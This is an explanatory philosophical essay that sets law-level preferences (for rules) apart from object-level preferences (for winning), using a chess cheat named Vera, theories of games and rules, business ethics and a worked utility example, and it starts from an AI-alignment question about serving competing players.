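# Preferring the rules and preferring to win: law-level and object-level preferences in agents

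## Wanting the game and wanting to win it

A law-level preference is about the rules or structure that govern a group of agents, including the agent who holds the preference. An object-level preference is about what one gets or achieves under those rules. Chess players ordinarily have both. They want a game in which bishops stay on their diagonals and the clock runs for both sides, and they also want to win. The two terms come from writing on AI alignment (the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want), but philosophers and economists have worked on closely related distinctions for much longer, and most of the questions this one raises are not about computers.

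People easily mistake a third preference, the compliance preference, for the law-level one. A compliance preference is a preference to keep the rules oneself. Suppose a player named Vera votes at her club's annual meeting to ban chess programs from the tournament and to put a metal detector at the door. On Saturday the detector is broken, and between moves she consults her phone in the toilet. Her vote may still have been sincere. She would rather play in a tournament where nobody, herself included, has computer help than in one where everybody does. But she lacks a compliance preference. Her vote was on a rule for the whole club, whereas consulting her phone changes only what she does and leaves the ban in force for her opponents.

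The opposite case is just as common. In chess, a player who has no legal move but is not in check is in stalemate, and the game is a draw. Plenty of people think the stronger side deserves the win. Such a person would vote to change the rule but still accepts the draw, so he has the compliance preference without the law-level one. The wish to win can also be missing, as when a father teaching his daughter the game insists on legal moves but hopes to lose.

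### Where the terms come from

Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment), introduced the terms "law-level" and "object-level" preferences in a 2021 post on selfishness, preference falsification and AI alignment. Preference falsification means claiming to want things one doesn't want, usually under social pressure. The two terms appear in a single sentence late in the post. Most of the post is about whose wants an AI should serve, and whether people who have learned to hide their own wants could build an AI that serves anyone's.

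Taylor begins by considering where to look for human values from the outside. She expects an outsider to find much less in what people share, such as legal codes or internet protocols, than in individual people. For example, when two computers open a connection, one sends a SYN message and the other must answer with SYN-ACK. Engineers chose that sequence so that machines could communicate, and it doesn't express anyone's deep values. Shared rules like this help people with different aims get along, but the aims themselves belong to individuals. She similarly distrusts "the common good" as a target. If everyone reports wanting the common good, and the common good is roughly an average of what everyone reports wanting, the phrase refers mostly to itself.

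Individual wants are partly selfish, and Taylor thinks this is hard to avoid, because Alice's nerves run to her own stomach and not to Bob's, so her brain looks after her own digestion. People who profess purely altruistic aims have therefore usually left out their selfish ones or disguised them. An institution that demands altruism has no good way to check whether it is getting any, so she expects it to get mostly pretence. She imagines an institution whose members must all maximise a function designed by a committee. Unless the committee has worked out what humans value, which she thinks would be extremely difficult, the institution's members are all working for something other than what humans value.

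Her alternative is to let people pursue their own aims, including selfish ones, under laws that they also will. She presents this as an argument for deontological ethics, which judges acts by rules and duties, over utilitarian ethics, which judges them by the total good they produce. Her two models are Kant's categorical imperative and mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested people produce a good outcome. She calls these a start and says there are probably better solutions.

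Taylor gives no worked example of the economic comparison, but an auction can serve as one. Suppose a bidder wants to buy a painting cheaply in a sealed-bid auction. She also has views on whether the winner should pay her own bid or only the second-highest one, and on whether the auctioneer may show one bidder's envelope to another. The mechanism is the set of rules that turns bids into an owner and a price, and she can care about both the mechanism and the painting without confusion. If she loses an honest auction, she still gets one of the things she wanted. The chess player's position differs in that the painting would exist without the auction, whereas it is at least doubtful that a checkmate would exist without chess.

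The evidence that people falsify their preferences on a large scale is thin. Taylor offers what she calls intuition pumps (children's stated values differ from adults', people claim not to mind which restaurant they go to) and cites other writers' estimates that most adults do it. When a commenter asked whether a person who lies about politics must also be lying about liking chocolate, the answer was that falsification spreads to many preferences but perhaps not all. The case for selfish aims under law doesn't depend on most of this. It assumes that people have some selfish aims and that altruism is hard to verify from outside, both of which are easy to accept.

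A further step in her case, which concerns contests, is weaker. Taylor argues that groups are more likely than individuals to have wants that nobody can reconcile. In her example, a hundred people compete, and each can burn one unit of her own energy to destroy ten units of somebody else's. A spiteful person loses one unit while the others lose about a tenth of a unit on average, so her share of the total falls. If there are only two teams, a team that burns one unit to destroy ten of the other side's increases its share. Taylor infers that spite belongs to groups. A commenter pointed to evidence that individuals also accept losses to hurt each other. The arithmetic also has a gap, because spite helps the team in her example only because there are two sides, and it would help one of two chess players for the same reason.

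### An AI for both players

Another reader of the post raised a different objection to the same weak point, suggesting that serving human wants may be a problem because so many of them are wants to come out ahead of other humans. The desire for status is one example, and much sexual rivalry is another. The reader asked whether it would make sense to build an AI aligned with both the White player and the Black player in a game of chess, compared the question to a koan, and drew the bleak conclusion that a truly good AI should not be aligned with humans at all.

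The puzzle depends on what alignment is. *The self-unalignment problem* describes the usual picture, in which alignment is a relation between a system and whoever it serves, and the system should do what that party wants. What alignment amounts to in practice therefore depends partly on what the party is like. If the party is two people who want incompatible things, the system can't do what both of them want.

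The reply in the thread divided the wish to compete into two parts. A chess player prefers to play chess, which includes preferring that the rules are followed, and, subject to playing chess, prefers to win. A pigeon on the board has no preference for playing chess, so its moves do not even count as attempts to win or lose. The reply identified the preference for a game under rules as a law-level preference in the post's sense. It applied the same distinction to sexual competition, where a person may want a world in which such competition runs along certain lines and also want to do well in it.

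Once a player's wish is separated into wanting the game and wanting to win it, an AI can help both players. White and Black disagree about who should win but agree about nearly everything else. They both want the clock to work, the pieces to start on the right squares, and the spectators to keep quiet. An AI acting as arbiter would serve them both without contradiction. The reader accepted this but objected that it does nothing to reconcile the players' wishes to win, since somebody still has to lose.

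"Subject to" in that reply could state a condition or a priority. As a condition, it means that Vera's wish to win is a wish about chess and lapses if no chess takes place, which is plausible for nearly every chess player. As a priority, it means that she would give up any chance of winning rather than break the rules. That is false of Vera, who has a phone in the toilet to cheat with, and it is an open question how many players it is true of.

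### Utility functions, rule sets and results

Describing the two preferences more exactly requires a few terms from decision theory and game theory. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers can also represent how strong those preferences are. Suppose Vera needs only a draw in the last round to take first prize. If a win has utility 1 and a loss has utility 0, and she is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble with a 95% chance of a win and a 5% chance of a loss, then her utility for a draw is 0.95. She still gets half a point for a draw, because the tournament's rules determine the score, whereas her utility measures what she wants.

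Some sets of preferences cannot be represented by giving higher numbers to preferred options. Chapman, in *Rational Choice and Categorical Reason*, gives the standard example of an agent who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Suppose a player would rather play blitz than rapid chess, rapid than classical, and classical than blitz. Whichever format the player chooses, they would prefer one of the others. Numbers cannot represent these preferences because the number for blitz would have to be greater than itself.

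A fair game and a won game may also be too different to put on one scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that most alignment work, in theory and in practice, treats human values as preferences, often under the name of reward or utility. It objects that utility representations neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure by which to trade one against the other. In chess, there may be no rate at which a player would exchange a fair game for a won one. This is possible, but Vera did trade one for the other on Saturday, and someone who would cheat for a first prize but not for a third seems to have something like an exchange rate.

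A rule set consists of the permitted moves and the outcome of each combination of moves. If a chess club decides that stalemate counts as a win, the pieces move as before, but the rule set is different because some sequences of moves now have a different outcome. An auction's rule set consists of the allowed bids and, for each combination of bids, who gets the painting and at what price.

A result is what each party has after a contest, described without mentioning the rules. "Vera goes home with £500 and her opponent with nothing" describes a result, but "Vera won a legal game by checkmate" does not, because "legal" and "checkmate" refer to the rules. Describing results this way lets us keep the result fixed while changing the rules. If Vera does not mind whether she gets £500 from a clean tournament or from one whose pairings the organiser rigged in her favour, then she cares only about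 results, at least as far as those two rule sets go. It is harder to say whether a description that leaves out the rules can still include "a win".

A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other side's loss. A chess game is worth one point in total, so relative to a draw, whatever White gains Black loses. But the players' utilities need not be zero-sum, and usually they aren't. If two people both enjoy an afternoon of chess, both are better off than if they had stayed at home, whoever wins.

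### What a law-level preference is not

Philosophers and economists had already drawn several distinctions that resemble the one between law-level and object-level preferences, but none is quite equivalent to it.

In Harry Frankfurt's 1971 terminology, a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Vera has one if she lies awake after a loss and wishes that she minded losing less. That wish is about her own mind rather than the laws of chess. Her vote for the metal detector was about what happens in the tournament hall, and she could have cast it without considering her motives. Her law-level preference is about tournaments and her object-level preference is about Saturday's game, so both are first-order desires. The word "level" can obscure this by suggesting that the law-level preference is about the object-level one. If Vera, phone in hand, wishes that she wanted to keep the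 rules, she has a second-order desire about a compliance preference.

In 1977 Amartya Sen suggested that people can rank whole preference rankings. On Saturday Vera ranks an honest win first, a win with the phone second, and an honest loss third. Another player also puts an honest win first but prefers an honest loss to a win with the phone. Vera may well believe that the other player's ranking is the better one to have, while still acting on her own. She would then be ranking rankings, whereas a law-level preference ranks sets of rules and can be one entry in a single ranking. A single ranking is enough to explain the gap between her vote and her conduct. She most prefers a ban that everyone but her obeys, then a ban that everyone obeys, and then a free-for-all. The vote was between the last two, while the broken detector made the first one possible.

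John Harsanyi's 1955 distinction between ethical and personal preferences is probably the one most likely to mislead, because rules and ethics seem to go together. A person's ethical preferences are those she has when she gives everyone's interests equal weight, as if she had an equal chance of being any one of them. Her personal preferences are those she has from her actual position. Suppose Vera is quick and votes for three-minute games because she wins those. Her preference is law-level and entirely personal. If she votes for longer games because most of the members enjoy them more, her preference is law-level and ethical. If she hopes that the boy who has lost every game this season will finally beat somebody, her preference is ethical and object-level, because it concerns a result and not the rules.

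A side constraint, in Robert Nozick's 1974 sense, is a limit on what one may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than a goal to be achieved as fully as possible. A player who treats the phone ban as a side constraint will not break it, even if her one offence would embarrass the organisers into mending the detector and so stop ten other cheats. A law-level preference can favour breaking it, since someone who cares above all about clean tournaments might smuggle in a phone to show that she could. The compliance preference is closer to a side constraint, but a preference can normally be outweighed. A man who keeps the rule when £100 is at stake and breaks it for £100,000 has a compliance preference of moderate strength. If he treated the rule as a strict side constraint, he would not break it for any sum.

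This last contrast exposes an ambiguity in the original formulation. Taylor describes law-level preferences as preferences about what legal structure to occupy, and then has people pursue their object-level aims "subject to obeying this legal structure". Wanting a structure is different from obeying it, and Vera only wants it. The chess reply is ambiguous in the same way, because its preference for playing includes a preference that the rules are followed but leaves open whether the player must follow them too. Most honest people both want the rules and obey them, which is presumably why nobody in the thread needed a separate word. But someone who can break a rule unobserved and leave it in force for everyone else can want the rule without obeying it.

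### Preferences that are not about rewards

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on alignment, came to a similar subject through a technical problem. He has proposed a way to turn a person's preferences into a utility function. The notes to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* describe it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a given reward, while the inverse problem is to work out from an agent's behaviour what reward it was after.

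In a separate post, Armstrong models a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward, or what the person is really after, and p is the planning algorithm that turns it into actions. For a chess player like Vera, R might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and p would be however she goes about finding moves, blunders included. Her wish for a game under the rules could go in R, as a reward for situations in which people keep the rules, or in p, as a planner that never considers an illegal move. Vera would make the same moves at the board either way, but she would have a reason to vote at the annual meeting only if the rules were in R.

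Armstrong's post lists things people care about that do not fit neatly into (p, R). Preferences about rules are not a separate category in it, but several items are closely related. One is how a situation came about. People resent an outcome that somebody forced or manipulated them into far more than the same outcome reached in a way they regard as natural. A player would feel this way about a win after learning that her opponent took money to lose. Another item is preferences over preferences, such as those of a religious believer who wants to go on believing and flinches from sceptical arguments. This is a second-order desire and has no bearing on rules. He also lists people's habit of reacting more to whether things are getting better or worse than to how good they are. For example, a chess player rated 1900 may be miserable because her rating was 1950 last year.

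The entry closest to chess is the one on values that make sense only in a certain context. Armstrong argues that most of the five categories in moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about, make less sense in the modern world than they used to. One is fairness, which he describes as "rendering justice according to shared rules". He says such values could be taken as a reason to preserve or recreate the contexts in which they make sense. Winning at chess is a clear example of a value that depends on context, and someone who wants to keep winning has a reason to want chess clubs to survive.

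Armstrong thinks the model can handle some awkward cases. Tribal loyalty fits once we identify the wish to stay in the group, because the rest is a means to that end. Some rule-keeping is surely like this too. A player who keeps the rules only so that the club will not expel her is acting sensibly on a wish to belong, and has no preference about rules that needs special treatment. For the cases that do not fit, Armstrong concludes that the format needs to be more complex, but he leaves open how much more.

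### Five senses of "separate"

Whether wanting the game can be separated from wanting to win it depends on the kind of separation, of which there are at least five.

The question may be about concepts. If winning at chess can't be defined without the rules of chess, then even a player who is indifferent to the rules needs them for her wish to win to have any content. The dependence does not obviously run the other way, since an arbiter can want a legal game without caring who wins.

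It may instead be about the utility function. Write $r$ for the rule set and $x$ for the result. The two preferences are additively separable if the agent's utility is a sum of a term for the rules and a term for the results:

$$U(r, x) = f(r) + g(x)$$

In that case, £500 adds the same amount to Vera's utility under every rule set. If it adds a lot in a clean tournament and nothing in a rigged one, her utility can't be written as such a sum.

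Separation in motive concerns why Vera wants the rules. She may have voted for the ban because she believes she is the best unaided player in the club. In that case she has an inherited preference, which depends entirely on the results she expects from the ban and will vanish if a stronger player joins. If she would still favour the ban even if it made no difference to the results she expects, she has a procedural preference.

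Telling the two preferences apart from behaviour is a problem for the observer. While the detector works, Vera, an honest player and the man who hates the stalemate rule all make legal moves and try to win, so a spectator cannot tell which of them wants what. Legal, winning moves may not even show that there is a preference behind them. *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that a chess program is not trying to win, because it does not react when its opponent makes an illegal move and does not seek out more games in order to win more. These are the right behaviours to look for, even if one could answer that training built the aim of winning into the program's choice of moves. Neither behaviour is a move in a normal game.

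Finally, there is separation in satisfaction, meaning that one preference can be satisfied when the other is not. After a decisive game of chess, both players have had the game they wanted, but only one has had the win. This happens often, and it separates the two preferences in this sense even if it turns out that winning can't be defined without mentioning the rules.

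## Why winning depends on rules, and where it does not

A pigeon that knocks over the white king has not beaten anyone at chess. The reply under Taylor's post explained this by saying that the pigeon has no preference for playing chess. If the same is true of people, nobody can want to win at chess without also wanting to play chess, so the object-level preference always comes with a law-level one.

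But the pigeon lacks more than a preference for the rules, because it has no idea that there is a game. Suppose a school makes a boy play on its chess team. He would not mind if chess disappeared, but he tries hard to win because he hates to lose in front of his team-mates. He can try to win because, unlike the pigeon, he understands what counts as a win. The pigeon therefore shows only that wanting to win requires some understanding of the rules, not that it requires a preference for them.

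A better argument starts from what winning is:

1. To win a game is to reach its goal by means that its rules allow.
2. A cheat uses means that the rules forbid.
3. So a cheat does not win.
4. Someone who wants to win therefore wants something that she can get only if the players keep the rules.
5. So someone who wants to win wants the players to keep the rules.

### Suits on the parts of a game

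The claim that a cheat cannot win comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits, whose dialogue *The Grasshopper* (1978) defends a definition of game-playing. First Things' *Rule-Governed Games* quotes a passage from the book in which he observes that the aim in golf is to get a ball into a hole in the prescribed way, not simply to get it there, so the rules of a game seem inseparable from its ends.

Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, had already distinguished three reasons a long-distance runner might give for entering a race. She might want to take part in it, to win it, or to cross the line ahead of the others. If she crossed the line first by cutting across the infield, she would not have won. She could also take a full part and come last. Suits calls crossing the line first the pre-lusory goal (from *ludus*, Latin for game), which one can describe without mentioning the game. Winning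 is the lusory goal, which one can describe only in terms of the game. He counts taking part as something people want out of life, like wealth or glory, rather than as a goal within the game.

A pre-lusory goal is close to what the previous section called a result. A description that leaves out the rules can include the runner's position at the tape, the entry in the record book and the cheque but, if Suits is right, not her win.

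The rest of Suits's analysis explains why. The rules of a game forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the pre-lusory goal. Shooting a boxer through the head would keep him down for a count of ten, but it would not win the match. Suits calls the rules that exclude such methods constitutive, and thinks that anyone who breaks one is no longer playing. He uses a conversation between two travellers to explain why anyone would accept a rule that makes things harder. Smith wants to get from A to C because there is a good concert at C, but an official tells him that he may not go through B, the quickest way. Smith starts a petition to revoke the rule. Jones refuses to sign it because he is in a race. He has no particular interest in being at C, and wants to get there without going through B, before Robinson does.

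Suits's "lusory attitude" is the acceptance of constitutive rules just so that the activity they make possible can take place. Jones has this attitude, which concerns his own conduct and is much closer to a compliance preference. He also has a view on whether the rule should stay in force, which is a law-level preference. The two go together so naturally in Jones that Suits doesn't need to separate them.

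Some of the people who spoil games care about the rules but not about winning, or the reverse. The Marginalian (2026) summarises three characters from *The Grasshopper* who spoil games. The trifler recognises the rules but not the goal, like a man who makes only legal chess moves but uses them to arrange his pawns in a pretty pattern. The cheat recognises the goal but not the rules, and the spoilsport recognises neither. Vera is a cheat, but she does recognise the rules to some extent, because she voted for the ban and is counting on her opponents to obey it.

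### Rules that make the moves possible

John Rawls gave a more general account of this dependence in his 1955 paper "Two Concepts of Rules", which contrasts two views of rules. On the summary view, a rule is a rule of thumb drawn from past decisions, and anyone may set it aside when a case looks exceptional. "Develop your knights before your bishops" is an example. On the practice view, rules define an activity, and certain actions do not exist outside it. Anybody can throw a ball, run or swing a piece of wood, but nobody can steal a base or strike out without baseball.

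Rawls imagines a batter who asks whether he can have four strikes. People would assume he was asking what the rule was. If he said he thought it would be best on the whole for him to have four this time, they would take it as a joke. He could still argue, on another day, that baseball would be a better game with four strikes. That argument would express a law-level preference, which the request for an extra strike does not, even though both are about the number of strikes.

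Rawls infers that the only way to do something a practice defines is to follow the rules that define it. This is true of some rules and doubtful of others. A runner who has taken a banned drug can still steal second base, because the rules that define stealing a base don't mention drugs. MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, recalls Craig Lehman's 1981 example of the pitcher Gaylord Perry. Many fans believed that Perry threw spitballs, which are illegal. Lehman asked whether anyone seriously wanted to say that no baseball game ever took place when Perry pitched.

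The two sorts of rule are usually called "constitutive" and "regulative", but philosophers use "regulative" in different ways. For John Searle, a constitutive rule creates the activity it governs, as the rules of chess do, while a regulative rule governs something people would do anyway, as table manners govern eating. Michael Ridge, quoted in Wolf-Root's *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game* (2018), calls a rule regulative if a player can break it, take a penalty and still be playing. The offside rule in football is regulative by Ridge's definition, but it seems constitutive by Searle's, because nobody could be offside if there were no football.

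Wolf-Root defends Suits by narrowing the claim about cheats. He points out that Suits defined playing a game, not a game. A golfer who nudges her ball a millimetre towards the hole is not playing golf at that moment, but she may be playing golf just before and just after. This avoids the absurd conclusion that one nudge stops the whole round from counting as golf. It also weakens the argument, because a golfer who nudged her ball once and finished ten strokes ahead would have played nearly all of her round and come first without the nudge. Wolf-Root still holds that nobody can win *by* cheating, which is compatible with her having cheated and won.

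The harder case is a player who cheats from start to finish. Ridge thinks it implausible that such a person never played. He reports that under the international chess federation's rules, a player whose first two moves are illegal loses the game and his rating falls, whereas a default would have left his rating unchanged. Ridge concludes that the player must have been playing, since nobody can lose a game he never played. Wolf-Root answers that the federation has to record something for every game, including those that never started. A sprinter who doesn't turn up for a semi-final also "loses" it, in the sense that he fails to qualify, even though he didn't run.

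This seems a fair answer, but it affects the argument about wanting to win. If a recorded loss need not be a real loss, the same is true of wins, and people who enter tournaments want recorded wins at least as much as real ones.

### The cheat who keeps the title

Suppose nobody ever finds out about Vera's phone. She goes home with £500, and the club paints her name on the board in the hall. Did she win?

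MacRae, interviewed in The Irish Times' *Can you cheat in sport and still be said to have won?*, sets out the view that cheats do not win. They may get the trophy, the money and the adulation, but these fruits of winning give only the appearance of having won. MacRae thinks this is right about chess and wrong about sports such as hockey and football. He borrows a distinction from the law, where a claim based on an invalid will simply fails, but a sole beneficiary who forged the signature can also be punished. The rules of chess specify every permissible move, so an illegal knight move is like a claim under an invalid will and has no standing in the game. In hockey, a slow defender who holds a fast forward does something wrong, but the foul is still part of the game because a match partly tests how players cope when they are outmatched. Whether cheats win at hockey is then an empirical question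 about referees, who miss things. "Cheats never win" is true of such sports only as praise for honest winners. Taken literally, MacRae adds, it would imply that any match in which an official's mistake affected the result was not a match at all.

Vera's case is hard to fit into this division. All her moves were valid, and the rule she broke restricts where a player may get her ideas. MacRae's criterion for chess is whether the moves are valid, so it does not void her win. But he adopts that criterion because chess tests strategic acumen and illegal moves are no evidence of it, and Vera's legal moves were no evidence of hers either. His criterion and his reason for it therefore lead to different conclusions about the most common modern way of cheating at chess.

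Wolf-Root discusses a similar case, in which a sprinter named Justin stays in his lane and starts after the gun in every round of the Olympics but has a banned drug in his system throughout. Wolf-Root explains how such a person can be both a player and a cheat by treating some games as nested inside others. One could similarly say that Vera won some games of chess but cheated at the tournament that contained them.

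We don't need to settle this for the argument about wanting, which depends on what Vera wanted. If she wanted the title, she got it by using her phone, but if she wanted to outplay her opponent, she failed, and she knew it while she was scrolling. Many cheats probably want both, which may be why some insist afterwards that they would have won anyway.

The five-step argument is sound, or nearly so, for the wish to outplay someone. Vera can't outplay her opponent unless she keeps the rules in this game, but it doesn't follow that she must like the rules, want other people to play under them, or prefer them to some alternative. A player who wants to outplay his opponent on Saturday can vote on Sunday to abolish the stalemate rule. So where the argument works, it ties the wish to win only to a compliance preference for that game, not to a law-level preference.

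### Fouls with a price

The premise that a cheat uses forbidden means is problematic because many people use forbidden means without cheating. For example, a hockey defender grabs a forward who is about to score, in full view of the referee, and skates to the penalty box. Suits addresses this difficulty with a third kind of rule, which carries a fixed penalty. A player can sometimes break such a rule for good tactical reasons and still be playing the game. The constitutive rules establish the penalty, so a defender who serves it is still playing within those rules.

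So cheating and rule-breaking are different things. Hsu likewise denies that cheating is merely breaking written rules in *Revisiting Fair Play*, which is partly about the "good foul". For MacRae, one thing that turns a foul into cheating is deliberately escaping detection and punishment, which the defender does not intend to do. The defender also has good reason to want the rule against holding, since without it the other side's defenders could hold his team's forwards without penalty. Nobody thinks him a hypocrite for having a law-level preference for a rule he has just broken on purpose.

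Comparing a penalty to a price can mislead, though. Someone who pays for a newspaper has done all that the newsagent wanted. MacRae describes penalties as attempts to restore what the foul took from the victim and to discourage the next one, and he thinks officials can never know whether they have restored enough. If two minutes in the box hurts the defender's team less than the goal the forward would have scored, the defender gains by fouling. Whether he owes the other team more than the two minutes depends on what the penalty is for, which may not be in the rulebook.

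### Playing for the money

The simplest case is a player who wants only the £500 and would be just as happy if the organiser posted her a cheque. For her, winning is a means to the money, keeping the rules is a means to winning, and cheating is an easier way to get the money if it is safe. Even if winning depends on following the rules, that gives her no reason to avoid safe cheating, because she doesn't care whether what she does counts as winning.

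She still depends on the rules. The organiser pays whoever he believes has won, using entry fees from forty people who thought they were entering a chess tournament. If they all came to believe the rules were being ignored, they would stop paying. An article from the International Olympic Academy calls the cheat a parasite because he needs a working system to exploit.

The original argument is still right that any player who wants a title or a prize needs other people to believe the rules are in force. She doesn't need to follow the rules herself and, strictly, she doesn't need the others to follow them either. If every player at the club cheated with a phone in the toilet and none of them suspected the others, the club would still award the title. Vera would dislike this because her chances would be worse, so she has a practical reason to want her opponents to be honest as well as to be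 thought honest.

The exception is a game played alone. A man who cheats at patience gets no title or money and can deceive only himself. The only kind of win he can have is one that depends on his following the rules.

An agent can also need rules in this way without preferring them. A pickpocket needs people to carry wallets but may have no opinion on whether they should. Vera's vote for the ban expressed a preference that the concept of winning did not require her to have.

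### Wanting to win for the sake of the game

The discussion so far has assumed that players want to win and has considered what that wish depends on. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that many players want to win only because they want the struggle of playing. *Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen 2019) calls this striving play, and distinguishes it from achievement play, in which someone plays in order to win. An achievement player may want the win for itself or for the money and honour that come with it. A striving player wants an absorbing afternoon, or some exercise, and adopts the wish to win because the afternoon would be no good without it.

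Nguyen's example is racquetball with his wife. He has no lasting interest in beating her, and it would be unpleasant if either of them always won, but the game is enjoyable only if he tries wholeheartedly while it lasts. Suppose a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept, but Nguyen thinks he could reasonably refuse because the lessons would ruin a good match.

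The refusal has other possible explanations. A man might badly want to win at racquetball and want even more to keep his wife as an opponent. Nguyen says that one player can have both motives. His second example is more convincing. In a party game he describes, players put paper bags over their heads and stumble about trying to pull off each other's bags. The winner is the last person wearing one, and the best part is watching how long it takes that person to realise they have won. The game is funny only if people try to win, but nobody would play it for the sake of winning.

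Players adopt the wish to win, but they have to really feel it for as long as the game lasts. Nguyen describes a friend's ten-year-old son who was beating his father at Monopoly. The boy enjoyed it so much that whenever his father was about to go bankrupt, he offered him cash to keep going. The boy was pursuing the struggle directly, and his odd behavior shows why players normally can't. They have to put the larger purpose out of mind and treat winning as if it mattered for itself. Nguyen calls such an aim a disposable end, since the player can drop it when the game ends.

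In the terms used here, a striving player's preference for playing comes first, and his wish to win is derived from it. He has no use for a phone hidden in the toilet, because it would spare him the struggle he came for. The philosopher Thomas Hurka reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. According to Nguyen's reply to his critics, *Defending Games*, Hurka locates the main good of games in achievement, whose value rises with its difficulty. Winning with a phone is less difficult, so it is less of an achievement. Either account could explain why many players don't cheat even when they could get away with it, but neither gives a player a reason to care whether other people cheat in their own games.

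Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, questions how cleanly the two motives separate in practice. She first considers the rival view that a striving player only pretends to want to win. On this view, a theatregoer whose heart races isn't really afraid, since he stays in his seat. Likewise, a player's sweaty palms over a board game need not show a real wish to win, since he does so little about winning the rest of the week. Camp thinks Nguyen and the pretence theorist agree on nearly all the facts and that it is hard to say what could decide between them.

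She agrees with Nguyen that the wish is real, but denies that players keep it separate from the rest of their lives. In her experience, even good players consider their friendships when choosing moves. She dislikes Monopoly partly because her ruthlessness at it reveals something about her character. And people who start playing for the struggle often find after an hour that they simply want to win. If she is right, which preference comes first depends on the player and the moment, and can change during a game.

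### When the prize exists anyway

Few people would want to be first across a line if there were no race, but many would want money, power or their liberty whether or not anyone had drawn up rules for competing over them. A grocer, a candidate and a defendant are in Smith's position, not Jones's, because they want to be at C.

Rawls had good reason to list trials, parliaments and markets alongside games as practices, since nobody can be acquitted without a court or elected without an election. But in these contests, unlike in games, people can usually get what they chiefly want without the result the rules define. A general can seize the treasury and the army without an electoral mandate, and a defendant who bribes a juror stays out of prison just as an innocent man does.

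*Cheating Pays* (Kadens, 2019) describes a seventeenth-century London grocer who cheated extensively and stayed in business even after he was publicly punished for it. He traded under the conditions in which theories of private ordering, which explain how merchants can keep one another honest without much help from the courts, predict that honesty will pay. One case can't show how common this was, but it does show that a trader can be exposed and still keep what he gained. If Vera's club finds out about the phone, it will strip her of the title, whereas a grocer caught selling short-weighted sugar still has the money he made from it. In this case, the customers apparently kept coming too.

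The argument from the meaning of "win" has very little force outside games. Jones can't get what he wants by going through B, whereas the grocer could and did. If the grocer prefers honest weights in the trade, he must have some other reason, such as that he also buys from wholesalers who use their own scales.

### The letter and the purpose

People in these contests also do things to each other that would be wrong within a family. A shop tries to take its neighbour's customers, and a barrister tries to make a nervous witness look unreliable. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that business ethicists have often gone wrong by looking for one uniform code, because dealings in a market follow a competitive logic while those inside a firm come under cooperative norms. A sales manager may try to ruin a rival firm's quarterly sales, but not a colleague's.

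Heath justifies competition by what it achieves, so he does not conclude that anything legal is fair. According to a review of his essay collection *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, he derives the rules of business from the conditions for Pareto-optimal efficiency, a state in which nobody's situation can improve without someone else's getting worse. Competition is permitted because it moves an economy towards that state. Where the written rules fail to secure this, competitors should respect the spirit of those rules and avoid tactics that work against the purpose of competing, so most market norms are norms of good sportsmanship.

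Suppose a firm sells a heater with a fault that no buyer could detect and no regulation mentions. It has broken no rule, but price competition is supposed to reward whoever makes the better heater for the money, and here it rewards whoever hides the fault. On Heath's view, the firm's licence to compete doesn't cover this, because the reason for the licence no longer holds. The same reasoning applies to the hockey defender. If the penalty for holding exists to protect fast skaters, and he has found a situation in which it doesn't protect them, then he has served the penalty and still worked against the rule's purpose.

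Sinnicks (2022), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, objects that the comparison with sport makes business look better than it is. It matters whether people chose to risk a harm. A boxer has agreed to let someone hit him, but the people of a town whose only factory closes because a foreign rival undercut it never entered a contest. Heath can reply that his case rests on efficiency and doesn't need their consent. This is true, but an outcome can be Pareto efficient and still leave some people with almost nothing, so the reply is unlikely to satisfy the townspeople.

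Sinnicks also argues that the goods people get from rivalry in sport go beyond sport's function. Nguyen's striving players are a good example, because they love the struggle and so have their own reason to protect it. Few people sell insurance because they love the struggle, so an appeal to the spirit of the game is less persuasive in an insurance office than on a tennis court.

More generally, purposes are harder to read than rules. The Society for the Rule of Law, an advocacy group, warns against politicians who use democratic procedures to subvert democracy, citing the Nazis in the 1930s, Putin and Orbán. It calls for a shared commitment to the goals that the rules were meant to promote. The warning is easy to accept in these extreme cases, but in an ordinary election each party may sincerely believe that the other's favourite tactic defeats the purpose of voting. In a trial, a barrister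 who shakes a truthful witness makes it harder to find out what happened, but she also forces the prosecution to prove its case, and both are among the purposes of a trial. Both sides can at least look up the letter of a rule, and Rawls considered it essential to a practice that its rules are publicly known.

Under Heath's standard, a competitor must also give something up before anyone has made his rivals do the same. The heater company's directors may sincerely think the law should require disclosure, and may lobby for it, while continuing to sell the heaters until the law changes. They want the rule to apply to everyone, including themselves, but do not yet follow it, and Vera could have described a similar position to the annual meeting.

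## Writing both preferences into one utility function

Vera's chess club is deciding how to set the pairings for its next tournament. Under rule A the organiser chooses them, and because he likes Vera, she would have a 0.6 chance of winning. Under rule B the members draw lots, and her chance would be 0.4. Vera thinks drawing lots is the right way to run a tournament, but she would also like to win.

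A utility function U(r, x) puts both preferences on one scale by assigning a number to each combination of a rule set r and a result x. "Winning" here means going home with the title and the £500. A player can do that however the club made the pairings, so the result is defined separately from the rules.

### A law-level preference with a price

In the additively separable case, Vera's utility is v(r) + w(x), a term for the rules plus a term for the result. She has to vote before she knows the result. What a rule set is worth to her at that point is v(r) plus the average of w(x), weighted by the chances she would have under r:

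$$V(r) = v(r) + \mathbb{E}[w(x) \mid r]$$

Let v(A) be 0 and v(B) be 3, and let a win be worth 10 and a loss 0. Rule A is worth 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 and rule B is worth 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, so Vera votes for rule B (lots). If a sponsor adds to the prize until a win is worth 20, rule A is worth 12 and rule B is worth 11, so she votes for rule A (the organiser). Rule A gives her an extra 0.2 chance of winning, so she switches to it when 0.2 times the value of a win is more than 3, which means a win must be worth more than 15.

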